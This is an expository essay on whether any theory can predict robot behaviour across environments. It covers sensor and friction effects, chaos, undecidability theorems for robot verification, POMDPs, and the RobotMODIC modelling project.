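# Theories that predict robot behaviour across environments, and what their absence means for robot verification

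## What a theory of robot behaviour would have to predict

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do next and acts on those surroundings with wheels, legs or arms. Its behaviour is what it does over time, such as the path it takes, the things it touches and whether it finishes its task. Engineers would like to predict that behaviour before they send a robot into a hospital corridor or a warehouse, and the people who work there have even more reason to want this. But the same machine running the same program can behave differently in two rooms, and robotics has no accepted theory that predicts behaviour from the machine, the program and the room.

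### One robot in two rooms

A wheeled delivery robot navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In a room with painted plaster walls and a dry floor, it crosses to the far door and stops where it should. It then runs the same program in a second room, where one wall is glass and the floor has just been mopped.

Glass can cause two opposite errors in a robot's map. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how laser light passes through a pane, so that the surface the robot could hit is missing from the map. Its remedy, which combines camera and lidar, mapped only 82% to 85% of the glass across nine building-scale scenes. *3DRef* (Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024) describes the reverse error, in which reflections appear on the map as "phantom" walls and the robot steers around obstacles that do not exist. Its data came from three lidars carried by hand through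 several indoor spaces. With one lidar, about 9% of the measured points in a mirrored corridor were reflections of things elsewhere, compared with about 2% in a set of office rooms. With a different lidar, the share in the same corridor was 29%.

The wet floor affects the robot through its wheels. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove one robot over five floor surfaces, repeatedly accelerating and reversing it, and compared its wheel speed with its body speed. The body lagged behind the wheels longest on soap and least on carpet. The pattern was regular enough for a classifier to identify the floor from the slip signal alone with 97.1% balanced accuracy.

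Other changes look drastic to a person but make hardly any difference. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a robot arm ran four programs learned from demonstrations, at about 519 lux and again at about 45. No program gained or lost more than one success in ten, and one did slightly better in the dimmer light. With only ten trials per program at each light level, the uncertainty for any single program is about 40 percentage points either way, but the analysis puts the probability of an average drop of 20 points or more at only 2.4%. The camera evened out the difference in light. A theory would therefore have to predict whether mopping the floor or dimming a lamp matters more, and how large each change looks to a person is a poor guide.

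### Robot, task and environment

Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, drew a triangle with the robot (its sensors, motors and build), the environment and the task at its corners. By "task" they usually mean the control program, which roboticists now mostly call a policy. A policy is the rule, hand-written or learned, that turns what the robot has sensed into its next action. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects what it senses or what its actions do, including layout, surfaces, light, objects and people.

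Nehmzow and Walker compare the robot to an analog computer. A lens computes the Fourier spectrum of an image, its breakdown into wave patterns, as light passes through it. In the same way, a robot "computes" its behaviour from its build, its program and its surroundings. But one gets an analog computer's answer by running it, and a theory would have to predict the robot's behaviour without running the robot.

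Three short equations describe how the corners of the triangle meet. Time runs in steps, numbered $t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f_r(s_t, a_t, e)$$

$$o_t = h_r(s_t, e)$$

$$a_t = \pi(o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, which consists of the robot's position and speed and the positions of the movable things around it. The action $a_t$ is what the robot does at that step, such as sending a command to the wheels. The environment is $e$, including any rules that govern how objects and people in it move. The function $f_r$ gives the next state from the present state, the action and the environment. The function $h_r$ gives the observation $o_t$, the sensor readings at step $t$. Both functions carry the subscript $r$ because they depend on the robot's body. For example, making the robot heavier changes $f_r$, and fitting a different lidar changes $h_r$. The policy is $\pi$. In real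 machines, sensor noise and slipping wheels add randomness, so $f_r$ and $h_r$ give probabilities of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

The mopped floor changes $f_r$'s output, because the same wheel command now produces a different movement. The glass wall changes $h_r$'s output, because the same position now produces different readings. Either change also affects later steps, since a wrong reading leads to a different action, which puts the robot somewhere else, where it senses something else again. This closed loop makes robots harder to predict than a program that labels photographs. Somebody can collect the photographs beforehand and check each label, but a robot's inputs depend partly on its own actions.

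The policy in the third equation takes the whole record of observations as input. In *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) define a policy as a map from everything the robot has sensed and done so far to its next action. They object to the common assumption that the latest camera image is enough. The image does not show the knife in the closed drawer, the weight of a box or what is in the next room. Two identical robots on the same spot with the same view may therefore act differently if only one of them looked into the drawer a minute ago.

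With this notation one can say what a predictive theory would be. Write $B(r, \pi, e)$ for what the robot actually does over some stated period from a given start. A predictive theory is a map $T$ that takes the robot, the policy and the environment and gives a predicted behaviour, with a stated error:

$$d\big(T(r, \pi, e),\, B(r, \pi, e)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The distance $d$ measures how far apart the predicted and actual behaviour are. It could be the distance in metres between two paths, or it could be zero if the robot succeeds or fails as predicted and one if it does not. The largest permitted gap is $\varepsilon$, and without it nobody could tell whether a prediction had failed or was only approximate. If the outcome depends partly on chance, the theory would also have to give the probability that the bound holds.

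Even a perfect theory $T$ would need a description of the environment $e$, and obtaining one is a separate problem. Komarraju and colleagues point out that engineers rarely know a floor's friction beforehand, and that it changes with the flooring, the cleaning and any spills. Anyone applying the theory would have to measure the room first or make a weaker claim than an exact forecast.

### One room, every room, the average room

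People who say that they can predict a robot may mean any of several claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The narrowest claim predicts what a particular robot will do in one known environment, to within $\varepsilon$. Factories have relied on such claims for decades. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, note that the maker of an assembly plant controls the conditions so strictly that all of a robot's behaviour there is predictable, including its decisions. They therefore call such a robot automated rather than autonomous.

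A much stronger claim covers an environment class, a stated set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ such as "all level, dry floors with opaque walls":

$$\text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E},\quad B(r, \pi, e) \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

The symbol $\varphi$ stands for a property of the behaviour, for example that the robot never touches a person. The claim need not specify the robot's path, as long as it says that the property holds in every room in the class. A single room in the class where the property fails refutes the claim.

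The remaining claim is about an average. It assumes an environment distribution, that is, a probability for each environment the robot might meet. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez put their goal for a general-purpose robot in this form. They want the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{w \in W} V(\pi, w)\, P(w)$$

Each $w$ is a possible world, $P(w)$ is its probability, and $V(\pi, w)$ is how much the engineers value the result of running policy $\pi$ in it. A world includes both the environment and the robot's objective. It can also include people and other robots, provided they can be modelled as following fixed strategies, which may be random and unknown. The formula does not extend to a full game-theoretic treatment, in which each party takes the others' strategies into account when choosing its own.

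Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez offer the sum as a specification for design and do not claim to be able to compute it. Computing it would require $V(\pi, w)$ for each world it covers, which means either running the robot in that world or predicting what it would do there. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also list the ability to give safety guarantees as a criterion separate from average performance.

Suppose a hospital has 100 rooms, 97 with plaster walls and three with glass ones. A robot crosses every plaster room safely and hits the wall in every glass one. An engineer who tested it in a plaster room correctly predicted that it would cross that room. The claim that its average success rate across the hospital's rooms is 97% is also correct. But the claim that it is safe in every room is false, and the other two claims do not make the glass rooms any safer for patients. If the same robot moves to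 a hospital where 40 of 100 rooms have glass walls, its success rate falls to 60%, because the rate depends on the building as well as the robot.

Requirements for real systems mix these kinds. Leahy and colleagues give two examples from driving. The first requires that accidents happen less than once per million hours in daylight on major highways, which is a claim about an average. The second requires a vehicle that sees a pedestrian to stop at least ten feet away, which is a claim about every case in a class. A single stop nine feet from a pedestrian would refute the second claim, but to measure the accident rate directly, a company would have to put unverified vehicles on the road for a very long time.

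### Verification, validation and certification

These distinctions matter most when somebody has to decide whether a robot may work near people. Engineers use three words for the steps involved.

Verification means showing that a system meets a written specification. Validation means showing that both the system and the specification suit the real use. Certification is an authorised body's formal judgement that the system meets the requirements for that use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as an independent body's finding that a system conforms to regulations, and calls the assessment legal rather than scientific.

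A brake test for a warehouse robot shows the difference between verification, validation and certification. In MiR's *Test braking distance*, a set of instructions for its mobile robots, the person setting up the robot on site drives it at a cardboard box five times at each speed and measures the gap left when it stops. MiR suggests 215 mm as a starting point for the smallest acceptable gap, or 65 mm if the staff wear safety shoes. Verification checks that the robot leaves 215 mm every time, while validation checks whether 215 mm is the right gap for this warehouse. The right gap depends partly on people's footwear, which can't be learned by measuring the robot. MiR says that a robot with the European CE mark needs a new CE certification if someone alters its protective fields, the zones around the robot in which an obstacle triggers a stop.

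Verification requires predicting the robot's behaviour in exactly the environments that the specification names, so a specification that covers few environments is easier to verify. Validation also requires knowing which environments the robot will actually encounter, because a robot that passes verification can still enter one that the specification omits. Certification doesn't strictly require a theory. It requires evidence that the authorised body will accept, so it can go ahead where science has no general answer, but it then has the same gaps as the evidence.

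Many autonomous systems never go through certification. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, 24% of 41 respondents said their system had gone through a certification process, and some of those named only an internal standard. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with a field in which development is well ahead of formal approval.

### Building before calculating

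Engineers have worked without a predictive theory before. Lyons and Arkin, in *Towards Performance Guarantees For Emergent Behavior*, recall that people built bridges for thousands of years before they had the mathematics to guarantee how a bridge would perform. In the 19th and 20th centuries, the projects became more ambitious, and some failed spectacularly because they lacked such guarantees.

Part of this applies very well to robots. Builders can make things that work long before anyone can calculate why, and their experience is a decent guide as long as the next bridge resembles the last one. The danger comes when they attempt something very different, such as moving a robot from an assembly plant to a family kitchen.

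The comparison with bridges fails because a robot operates in a closed loop. A bridge engineer has to determine whether the structure will bear traffic and wind, but the bridge does not choose actions from what it senses. A robot does, so its next difficulty depends on what it has just done, which in turn depends on how it interpreted the room. Bridge builders who were unsure of the load could also use more stone, at some expense. For robots, extra caution against one fault often causes another: if the software marks every doubtful patch as glass, the robot stops hitting walls but will not cross open floor. Guo and colleagues therefore treat avoiding walls and crossing open floor as separate requirements. Lyons and Arkin, who go on to propose a method of proof, write that guaranteeing performance requires modelling all the interactions between the environment and the robot, and the list of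 those is open-ended.

Roboticists currently work largely by trial and error. In 2003, Nehmzow and Walker criticised mobile robotics for relying, with very few exceptions, on this method and on "existence proofs". A researcher writes a program, runs it on a model and on the robot, and adjusts it repeatedly until the behaviour looks close enough to what was wanted. The result shows that a robot can produce the behaviour, but not how to produce it in general, and it typically holds only in a very narrow range of situations. *Task identification and characterisation in mobile robotics through non-linear modelling* adds that without a theory to design from, development can be costly, slow and prone to error.

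An existence proof is a sound claim about one environment, and is wrong only when read as a claim about a class of environments. MiR's brake test also uses trial and error, deliberately. MiR can say that doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, but it says only that a more slippery floor lengthens the distance, not by how much. Whoever sets up the robot must therefore test it under its operating conditions and keep adjusting until it stops in time in every test. This method works well for the one warehouse where the tests are done.

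A theory of robot behaviour would have to predict how a robot will perform where nobody can try it first. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, writes of designers' "poor capacity" to predict the systems they are developing. Her example is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak. Rescuers can equip the robots with long-range sensors, which let them communicate over greater distances but make them move very slowly, or with short-range sensors, which make them faster but require them to stay closer together. According to Schiaffonati, nobody can tell which is better for the building before sending the robots in, because no framework exists for predicting it. She mentions early methods for estimating how well a robot will do in a setting where it has not yet operated, but regards them as only a beginning. She says designers find it very hard to foresee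 even a setting slightly different from the one used in testing.

Schiaffonati calls this condition severe uncertainty, meaning ignorance that is difficult to express even as probabilities. If she is right, engineers can't solve the problem by predicting averages instead of exact outcomes. The sum that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez want to maximise requires a value of $P(w)$ for every world the robot might enter, and it is hard to see how engineers would get those values for a damaged building full of gas.

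## Arguments that no general theory is possible

Schiaffonati describes a gap in what engineers can do today, which better methods might close. Other writers have argued that no method ever will. Some of their arguments are based on details of the environment that are too small to measure but still change what the robot does. Others are based on the fact that nobody can work out in general what a program will eventually do, even in an empty room.

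### Small differences that grow

In the early 1990s, a roboticist wrote an essay for a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on applying AI theory to real mobile robots. The essay calls itself "unscientific" and aims to spark debate. It is probably *On the Role of Theory in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, which AAAI (1992) lists among that year's symposium papers, and its author was probably Erann Gat, who published several papers on the same problem. Its subject is the robot in an "unengineered" environment, a place that nobody has arranged to suit the machine. The argument has four steps:

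1. Working robots tend to behave chaotically, so very small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.
2. Unengineered environments contain variations that nobody can model.
3. The effects of these variations will therefore always make the robot's behaviour unpredictable.
4. So nobody can devise a formal theory that predicts such robots strongly.

Chaos has an exact meaning here. Suppose two copies of a robot start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart. In a chaotic system, the gap between them grows roughly exponentially until it is about as wide as the room allows:

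$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, which researchers have estimated from the recorded paths of real robots. If it is positive, a forecast of the path fails once the gap exceeds the permitted error $\varepsilon$, at about

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 per second, that an engineer knows the starting position to within a millimetre, and that the forecast may be wrong by up to a metre. The forecast then lasts about 69 seconds. If the engineer measures the starting position a thousand times more precisely, to within a micrometre, the forecast lasts about 138 seconds. Each further 69 seconds requires another thousandfold improvement in precision.

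A round pillar can make a small difference between two robots' paths grow. If a robot drives straight ahead and turns away from obstacles at the angle at which a ball would bounce off them, two copies that reach the pillar a millimetre apart meet its surface at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. The gap between them widens as they drive on, and it widens faster after the next pillar. But two copies that reach a flat wall in parallel also leave in parallel. The same robot with the same program can therefore be chaotic in a room with pillars and quite orderly in an empty rectangular one.

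There is decent evidence that even very simple robots can be chaotic. A Braitenberg vehicle is a robot whose sensors drive its wheels almost directly, with little program in between. Rañó, in *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, proves that one type of Braitenberg vehicle moves like a mass in a potential well, much as a ball rolls around in a bowl, and can therefore be chaotic. *Deterministic chaos in mobile robots* applies several nonlinear tests for chaos to the recorded positions of robots that repeated the same actions. But the essay needs more than this, because its first step is about what working robots *tend* to do, and a proof that one kind of vehicle can be chaotic doesn't show how common chaos is among the others.

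### What chaos leaves predictable

The step from chaos to the absence of any strong theory is the weakest in the argument. It works if a prediction has to give the robot's path, but a theory could instead predict that the path stays within certain limits, even when the motion is chaotic. Rañó's own paper, for example, proposes steering the vehicle by the amount of free space it senses, to make it move chaotically without collisions. If the method works, one can predict that the robot won't hit anything in the next ten minutes without being able to predict where it will be by then.

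Behaviour-based robots react to their surroundings through many simple rules. Ronald and Sipper (2001) write that these robots, unlike industrial robots, must be allowed some "unsurprising surprise". The phrase suits a machine that moves within known limits but whose path nobody can predict.

Feedback also weakens the first step of the essay, because a robot that keeps correcting itself can make differences shrink. Suppose a robot steers towards a distant target in direction $\psi$ and turns faster the further its heading $\phi$ is from that direction:

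$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -k(\phi - \psi)$$

Two copies that start with headings $\delta_0$ apart will be $\delta_0 e^{-kt}$ apart after time $t$. With $k$ at 0.5 per second, a difference of 20 degrees falls to one degree in six seconds. This is the chaos formula with the sign reversed. The direction $\psi$ is called an attractor because nearby headings converge on it. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum present a steering method based on this principle, in which targets attract the heading and obstacles repel it. The designer keeps the robot in an attractor, so only has to design the attractors, which is much easier than designing every path the robot might take to them.

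The same slides also show where this protection fails. When two obstacles stand close together, the direction between them repels the robot, and it goes around one side or the other. As the obstacles move apart, an attractor appears between them and the robot can go through the gap. Near the width at which this happens, a slightly wider gap can switch the route from around the obstacles to between them. Feedback therefore erases small differences almost everywhere, but it can enlarge them at the points where the robot's route can switch, and a cluttered room contains many such points.

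Because the world is unpredictable, Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, advises engineers to let a robot store information only at a high level of abstraction. The stored information can guide the robot's actions, but current sensor readings should control them directly. For example, a robot can store the fact that the kitchen lies beyond the hall, but it should use its sensors to locate the chairs instead of relying on a prediction of where they will be. The robot also needs a way to detect failures and recover from them. Gat reports that robots built on these principles carried out complex navigation tasks in simulation and in the real world.

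### Averages without paths

Chaotic systems can also have predictable averages. Gat's *Towards Principled Experimental Study of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (1995) begins as pessimistically as the essay, concluding that robotics has an inadequate basis for predicting how robots will behave in unengineered environments. It proposes running reproducible experiments on real robots and analysing the results statistically. It finds that the time a robot takes and the distance it travels are less closely correlated than researchers often assume, and that both follow an exponential distribution rather than a bell curve.

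The shape of the distribution matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the average. If times are exponential with mean $\mu$, the probability that a run takes longer than $t$ is

$$P(\text{time} > t) = e^{-t/\mu}$$

With a mean of ten minutes, about 5% of runs take longer than half an hour, and one in 400 takes longer than an hour. Under a bell curve with the same mean and spread, fewer than one run in a million would take over an hour. An engineer who knew the average but assumed a bell curve would hardly ever expect the robot to get badly stuck. Gat also reports that a simulation predicted the real robot's behaviour to a statistically significant degree, which is at least a start on the controlled test the essay invites.

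Robohub's *What we talk about when we talk about robotics* (2017) asks whether there is a kind of "robotics thermodynamics". Thermodynamics predicts the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules. In the early 2000s, Kristina Lerman, Alcherio Martinoli and colleagues similarly predicted the behaviour of a team of robots without following each one. The robots wander around an arena and pull sticks out of holes. Each stick is too long for one robot to pull out alone, so a robot that finds one pulls it partway out and waits for another robot to help. If none comes, it eventually lets go and resumes its search.

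Nobody can say which robot will find which stick. But take $K$ robots and $M$ sticks, and let $n$ be the number of robots that are holding a stick and waiting. In a simplified version of the model, where a waiting robot gives up after an average time $\tau$, this number changes as follows:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha (K-n)(M-n) - \alpha (K-n)\,n - \frac{n}{\tau}$$

Each of the $K-n$ searching robots finds any given stick at the rate $\alpha$. The three terms are, in order, the rates at which searching robots find a free stick and start to wait, waiting robots get help, and waiting robots give up. The team therefore pulls out sticks at the rate $\alpha(K-n)n$, which is highest when half the robots are searching and half are waiting.

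One can then calculate how long a robot should wait. If there are fewer robots than sticks, setting $n$ to $K/2$ and the rate of change to zero gives

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\alpha (M-K)}$$

When there are fewer robots than sticks, waiting less than the best time wastes encounters, while waiting longer leaves too few robots searching. If three robots with eight sticks wait indefinitely, they will end up holding one stick each, with no robot left to help. If there are at least as many robots as sticks, the equation gives no best waiting time, and waiting longer always helps. The full model reproduced this difference between the two cases, which had already appeared in experiments and more detailed simulations.

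This is a real prediction about machines whose individual paths nobody could forecast, but it depends on $\alpha$, which varies with the room. In an open arena, $\alpha$ is roughly the robot's speed times the width of the strip it searches, divided by the floor area. That estimate fails in a room full of furniture, where somebody has to measure or simulate the rate. A laboratory arena is also about as engineered as an environment can be.

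So the essay's challenge is still partly open. Chaos rules out long forecasts of exact paths wherever $\lambda$ is positive, and no improvement in sensors will change that by much. It doesn't rule out claims that hold for every room in a class, or claims about an average, but those claims require knowledge of the rooms. The essay's remark that environments contain variations nobody can model therefore holds up better than its mathematics of chaos.

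### Why no tool can check every program

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions nobody can build a tool that reads any robot's program and determines whether the robot will always obey a given rule. The result holds for almost any rule.

The proof adapts Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't automatically carry over to robots. Unlike an ordinary program, which takes an input, computes and normally stops, a robot's program may run for ever, must respond to each new input within a bounded time, and usually can't be joined to another robot's program to make a larger one.

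Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore model a robot as a source of endless streams. In each cycle, the robot reads an observation $o$ and responds with an action $a$, so a run looks like this:

$$(o_0, a_0)(o_1, a_1)(o_2, a_2)\ldots$$

Let $L_R$ be the set of all the streams that robot $R$ can produce in the situations it can encounter. A property $P$, such as obeying traffic rules, is also a set of streams, $L_P$, which contains every stream that complies. The robot has the property if all its streams comply:

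$$R \text{ satisfies } P \iff L_R \subseteq L_P$$

The theorem covers properties that are both non-trivial and regular. A property is non-trivial if some robots have it and others lack it. It is regular if it meets two conditions. First, a stream that violates the property must still violate it when the robot idles for a while beforehand. Second, if idling forever violates the property, then being active for a while and then idling forever must also violate it.

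The proof ties such a property to the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every computation. Take the rule "the arm never moves while the person sensor is on". A robot that always stands idle obeys it. Now take some robot that breaks it, call it the offender, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose any computation, for example a search for a counterexample to some unsolved conjecture about whole numbers.
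2. Build a robot that stands idle and runs a few steps of this computation in every cycle, so that it always responds in time.
3. Program it to behave exactly like the offender from the moment the computation stops, if that moment ever comes.

This robot breaks the rule if and only if the computation stops. A tool that could determine whether any given robot breaks the rule could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In the example, the tool would settle the conjecture by inspecting the robot before it moves.

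Some rules, such as "keeps returning to the front door", forbid a robot from standing idle for ever. For these, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reverse the construction by starting with a robot that obeys the rule and making it go idle for good if the computation stops. They add that, for a non-trivial property, no procedure can even list all the compliant programs. A sound method of proof will therefore always miss some robots that obey the rule, however long it searches.

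The undecidability argument does not depend on the environment. The hidden computation does not use the sensors, so the difficulty remains even in an empty room with perfect lighting and a floor of known friction. Chaos does depend on the environment, and simplifying the program does not rule it out, since a vehicle with almost no program can be chaotic in certain surroundings.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

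The theorem assumes that the robot's processor is as powerful as a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, or that the robot can send its hidden computation to an outside computer of that power. Real computers have finite memory. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point out that if finite-state automata can describe both the robot's streams and the property, an algorithm can decide whether the robot complies.

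That may be little help in practice. One kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible contents, a number with almost 2,500 digits, so a method that inspects each state in turn will never finish. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) also consider robots with bounded memory in an earlier report, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour of Robots*. In their setting, an observer reads a robot's program and watches the robot interact with others. They argue that for any checking module the observer might use, a robot can be designed that the module will judge wrongly. They conclude that an observer cannot always judge correctly, "or at least, not within feasible resource bounds".

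Regularity excludes more rules than it first seems to. Consider the rule "touches nobody during the first hour". A robot that touches someone after 59 minutes breaks it, but the same robot would comply if it first stood idle for two minutes, because the contact would then come after the hour had ended. The rule therefore isn't regular, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The deadline makes it possible in principle to check the rule by trying every possible sequence of sensor readings for an hour, since each cycle allows only finitely many readings. But even a robot with a single on-off sensor that it reads ten times a second could meet $2^{36{,}000}$ different sequences, which is far too many to try in practice.

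### A robot that waits for the verdict

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen have a further theorem about a verifier that tests the robot as well as reading its program. The verifier has the whole program, can give the robot any inputs, and must answer yes or no after a finite time. It doesn't have to be an algorithm. The robot has access to the verifier's progress and its verdict.

The proof resembles the liar paradox. Somebody builds a robot that breaks the rule if the verifier's verdict is that it will obey, and obeys if the verdict is that it won't. Either verdict is therefore wrong. The theorem doesn't require a processor of unlimited power, so it also holds when memory is finite.

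The theorem's other assumptions are easier to attack. The verifier must give the same answer whichever test it runs, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen describe as a strong requirement. More importantly, the robot must be able to find out the verdict. A laboratory can keep the verdict off the robot's network, and most manufacturers don't want to build a robot that acts contrary to its inspectors' verdict. These objections don't affect a more ordinary lesson of the theorem, that a finite test doesn't reveal what a program will do after the test if some later event can switch its behaviour.

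Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to stop a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This seems to go too far. Their theorems concern judging whether a robot will *always* comply, whereas a governor may only need to recognise a forbidden action and block it. For example, a simple switch between the program and the motor can enforce the rule that the arm never moves while the person sensor is on, without analysing the program. Their conclusion is more plausible for a rule like "treat patients fairly", which such a switch can't enforce because no single motor command breaks it.

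### What remains possible to verify

The Rice-type theorem shows that no single method gives the right answer for every program. It does not show that verifying a particular robot is impossible. An engineer certifying one delivery robot has to settle only that case, and may well find a proof. As an extreme example, a robot that always stands idle obviously complies with the rule about the arm.

Engineers can also write only programs they know how to check. They can restrict the controller to a small number of states, or use a programming language too limited to express the hidden computation in the proof. A neural network that maps the current camera image to a motor command and keeps no memory between images can't run a computation across many cycles either. Checking what such a network does for every possible image may still be extremely hard, but that difficulty comes from the size of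 the problem.

Another response to the theorem is to accept a cautious checker. Suppose a checker approves a program only if every motor command passes through a speed limiter. It will reject many programs that would have kept to the speed limit, but every program it approves will keep to it as long as the limiter and the motors work. The theorem shows that no checker can be right about every program, but certification doesn't need one that is, because a manufacturer can rewrite a rejected program until it passes.

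All these methods, like the theorem itself, take as given the situations that the robot can encounter, so the problem of validation remains.

### A model that fits almost every robot

The nearest thing to a general theory of robots is probably the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It amounts to the equations for a robot in a room with the probabilities written out and a score added. A POMDP consists of the following:

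- a set of states $s$ that the world can be in, which the robot can't see directly;
- a set of actions $a$, with the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that an action taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a set of observations $o$, with the probability $P(o \mid s')$ of each observation in each state;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, and usually a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that makes later rewards count for less.

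Because the state is hidden, the robot has to act on a belief $b$, which gives a probability for each state. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Suppose a robot assigns a 10% probability to a glass wall blocking its way. Its lidar reads "clear" 95% of the time when the way is open and 80% of the time when there is glass. After one "clear" reading, the probability of glass falls only to about 8.6%. Suppose also that arriving quickly earns 10 points, a collision loses 100, and creeping forward slowly enough to make contact harmless earns 6 whether or not there is glass. Driving at full speed has an expected value of about 0.6 points, so the robot should creep. The model explains why a robot with a poor sensor should be careful, and it gives the probability of glass below which caution is no longer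 worthwhile.

POMDPs are so general that some questions about them are undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP without a time limit, whether some policy scores above a given threshold. They adapted an older result about probabilistic automata, which are machines with finitely many states that change state at random as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can decide whether some string will bring such a machine to an accepting state with more than a given probability. This is a special case of the POMDP problem in which the robot's sensors report nothing, so a plan is just a string of actions and choosing the best plan means choosing the best string.

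If the task has a time limit, an algorithm can find the best policy, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. A robot with five actions and ten possible observations can have about $10^{34}$ different histories after 20 steps, and a good policy may need to treat any of them differently. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best score to any desired accuracy by ignoring rewards far in the future, but it still has to deal with the same exponential growth.

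This result concerns *finding* a good policy, though, and predicting a policy that somebody has already written is a different problem. Suppose that the policy has a finite number of memory states $m$. It takes the action $a_m$ in memory state $m$ and moves to memory state $m'$ after observing $o$. Its expected score from any starting point then satisfies

$$V(s,m) = R(s, a_m) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,o} P(s' \mid s, a_m)\, P(o \mid s')\, V(s', m')$$

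If the model has finitely many states and observations, there is one linear equation for each pair of $s$ and $m$, and a computer can solve them by standard methods unless there are too many. So a POMDP predicts how well a given robot will do on average in a given environment, as long as somebody supplies the probabilities for that robot in that environment. For prediction, the lack of these probabilities is a bigger obstacle than the undecidability theorem, which gets more attention.

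### A field before its paradigm

Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, looked for a general theory for years and found nothing closer than POMDPs. In *Why Robotics is a Pre-Paradigm Field*, Tellex and Watkins (2026) describe the POMDP as the simplest known model that captures everything a robot can do, but complain that it doesn't help with the computation. They compare it to Python, which is also undecidable in general but which people still use to write useful programs. Much of the work in Tellex's group has been adding structure to particular POMDPs so that a computer can handle them. An attempt to include mapping in the framework stalled because it was unclear what reward a robot should get for making a map.

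Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a science matures when its practitioners converge on an organising principle, which he called a paradigm. Tellex and Watkins give the periodic table and the germ theory of disease as examples. In their view, robotics has a well-defined problem, many candidate principles and pieces of theory, but no convergence. *Gaps*, on the blog Robotistry, makes a similar complaint from a practical perspective. Electrical engineers agree that Ohm's law is a fundamental tool, but roboticists have not agreed on a definition of "robot". The only laws the blog offers are jokes, such as the one that on a good day half the robots in the lab are working.

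Unlike the impossibility arguments, these complaints allow that a general theory could still be found. Tellex and Watkins think a unified theory is missing, and they subtitle their essay as a step towards one. If they are right, the field lacks a theory partly because it is young. The theorems would still hold even if the field developed a successful paradigm, just as chemists have the periodic table but still can't forecast the path of a single molecule in a flask.

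Tellex and Watkins also describe a bet that many companies are now making, including Physical Intelligence, Figure, Google DeepMind and Tesla. The companies train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on huge amounts of internet data. They then refine it with recordings of people controlling robots and let it improve through practice. Tellex and Watkins allow that this approach might be the paradigm, but also that it might be "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen, which he isolated in 1774 and misunderstood for the rest of his life.

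If this bet succeeds, it would produce better robots but might not produce better predictions of their behaviour. Tellex and Watkins note that deep learning still lacks the theory one might want about why it works and how long training will take. A company could build a robot that works in nine kitchens out of ten and still be unable to tell, before using it in a particular kitchen, whether it will fail there.

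## Measuring and modelling one robot in a known room

In the 2000s, a group of roboticists tried to build the missing theory of robot-environment interaction from measurements, probably the most direct attempt anyone has made. The core members of the project, called RobotMODIC, were Ulrich Nehmzow at the University of Essex, Stephen Billings at Sheffield and Roberto Iglesias at Santiago de Compostela. In *RobotMODIC Modelling, Identification and Characterisation of Mobile Robots*, Nehmzow, Kyriacou and Iglesias (2004) aimed to find equations for how a robot's motors respond to what it senses and for how its surroundings appear to its sensors. These are the policy $\pi$ and the sensor function $h_r$ respectively, worked out from recordings of a real robot.

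### How long a forecast lasts

Before anyone can model a robot's behaviour, they need a way to measure it. Nehmzow and Walker chose the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the growth rate of small differences. If $E_k$ is the gap between two copies of the robot after $k$ time steps of length $\Delta t$, then

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \lim_{E_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{n\,\Delta t}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln\left|\frac{E_k}{E_{k-1}}\right|$$

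Each ratio is the factor by which the gap grows in one step, and $\lambda$ is the average of the logarithms of these factors, per second. The gap has to start vanishingly small because a gap as wide as the room can't grow further. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and a single positive exponent is enough to make it chaotic.

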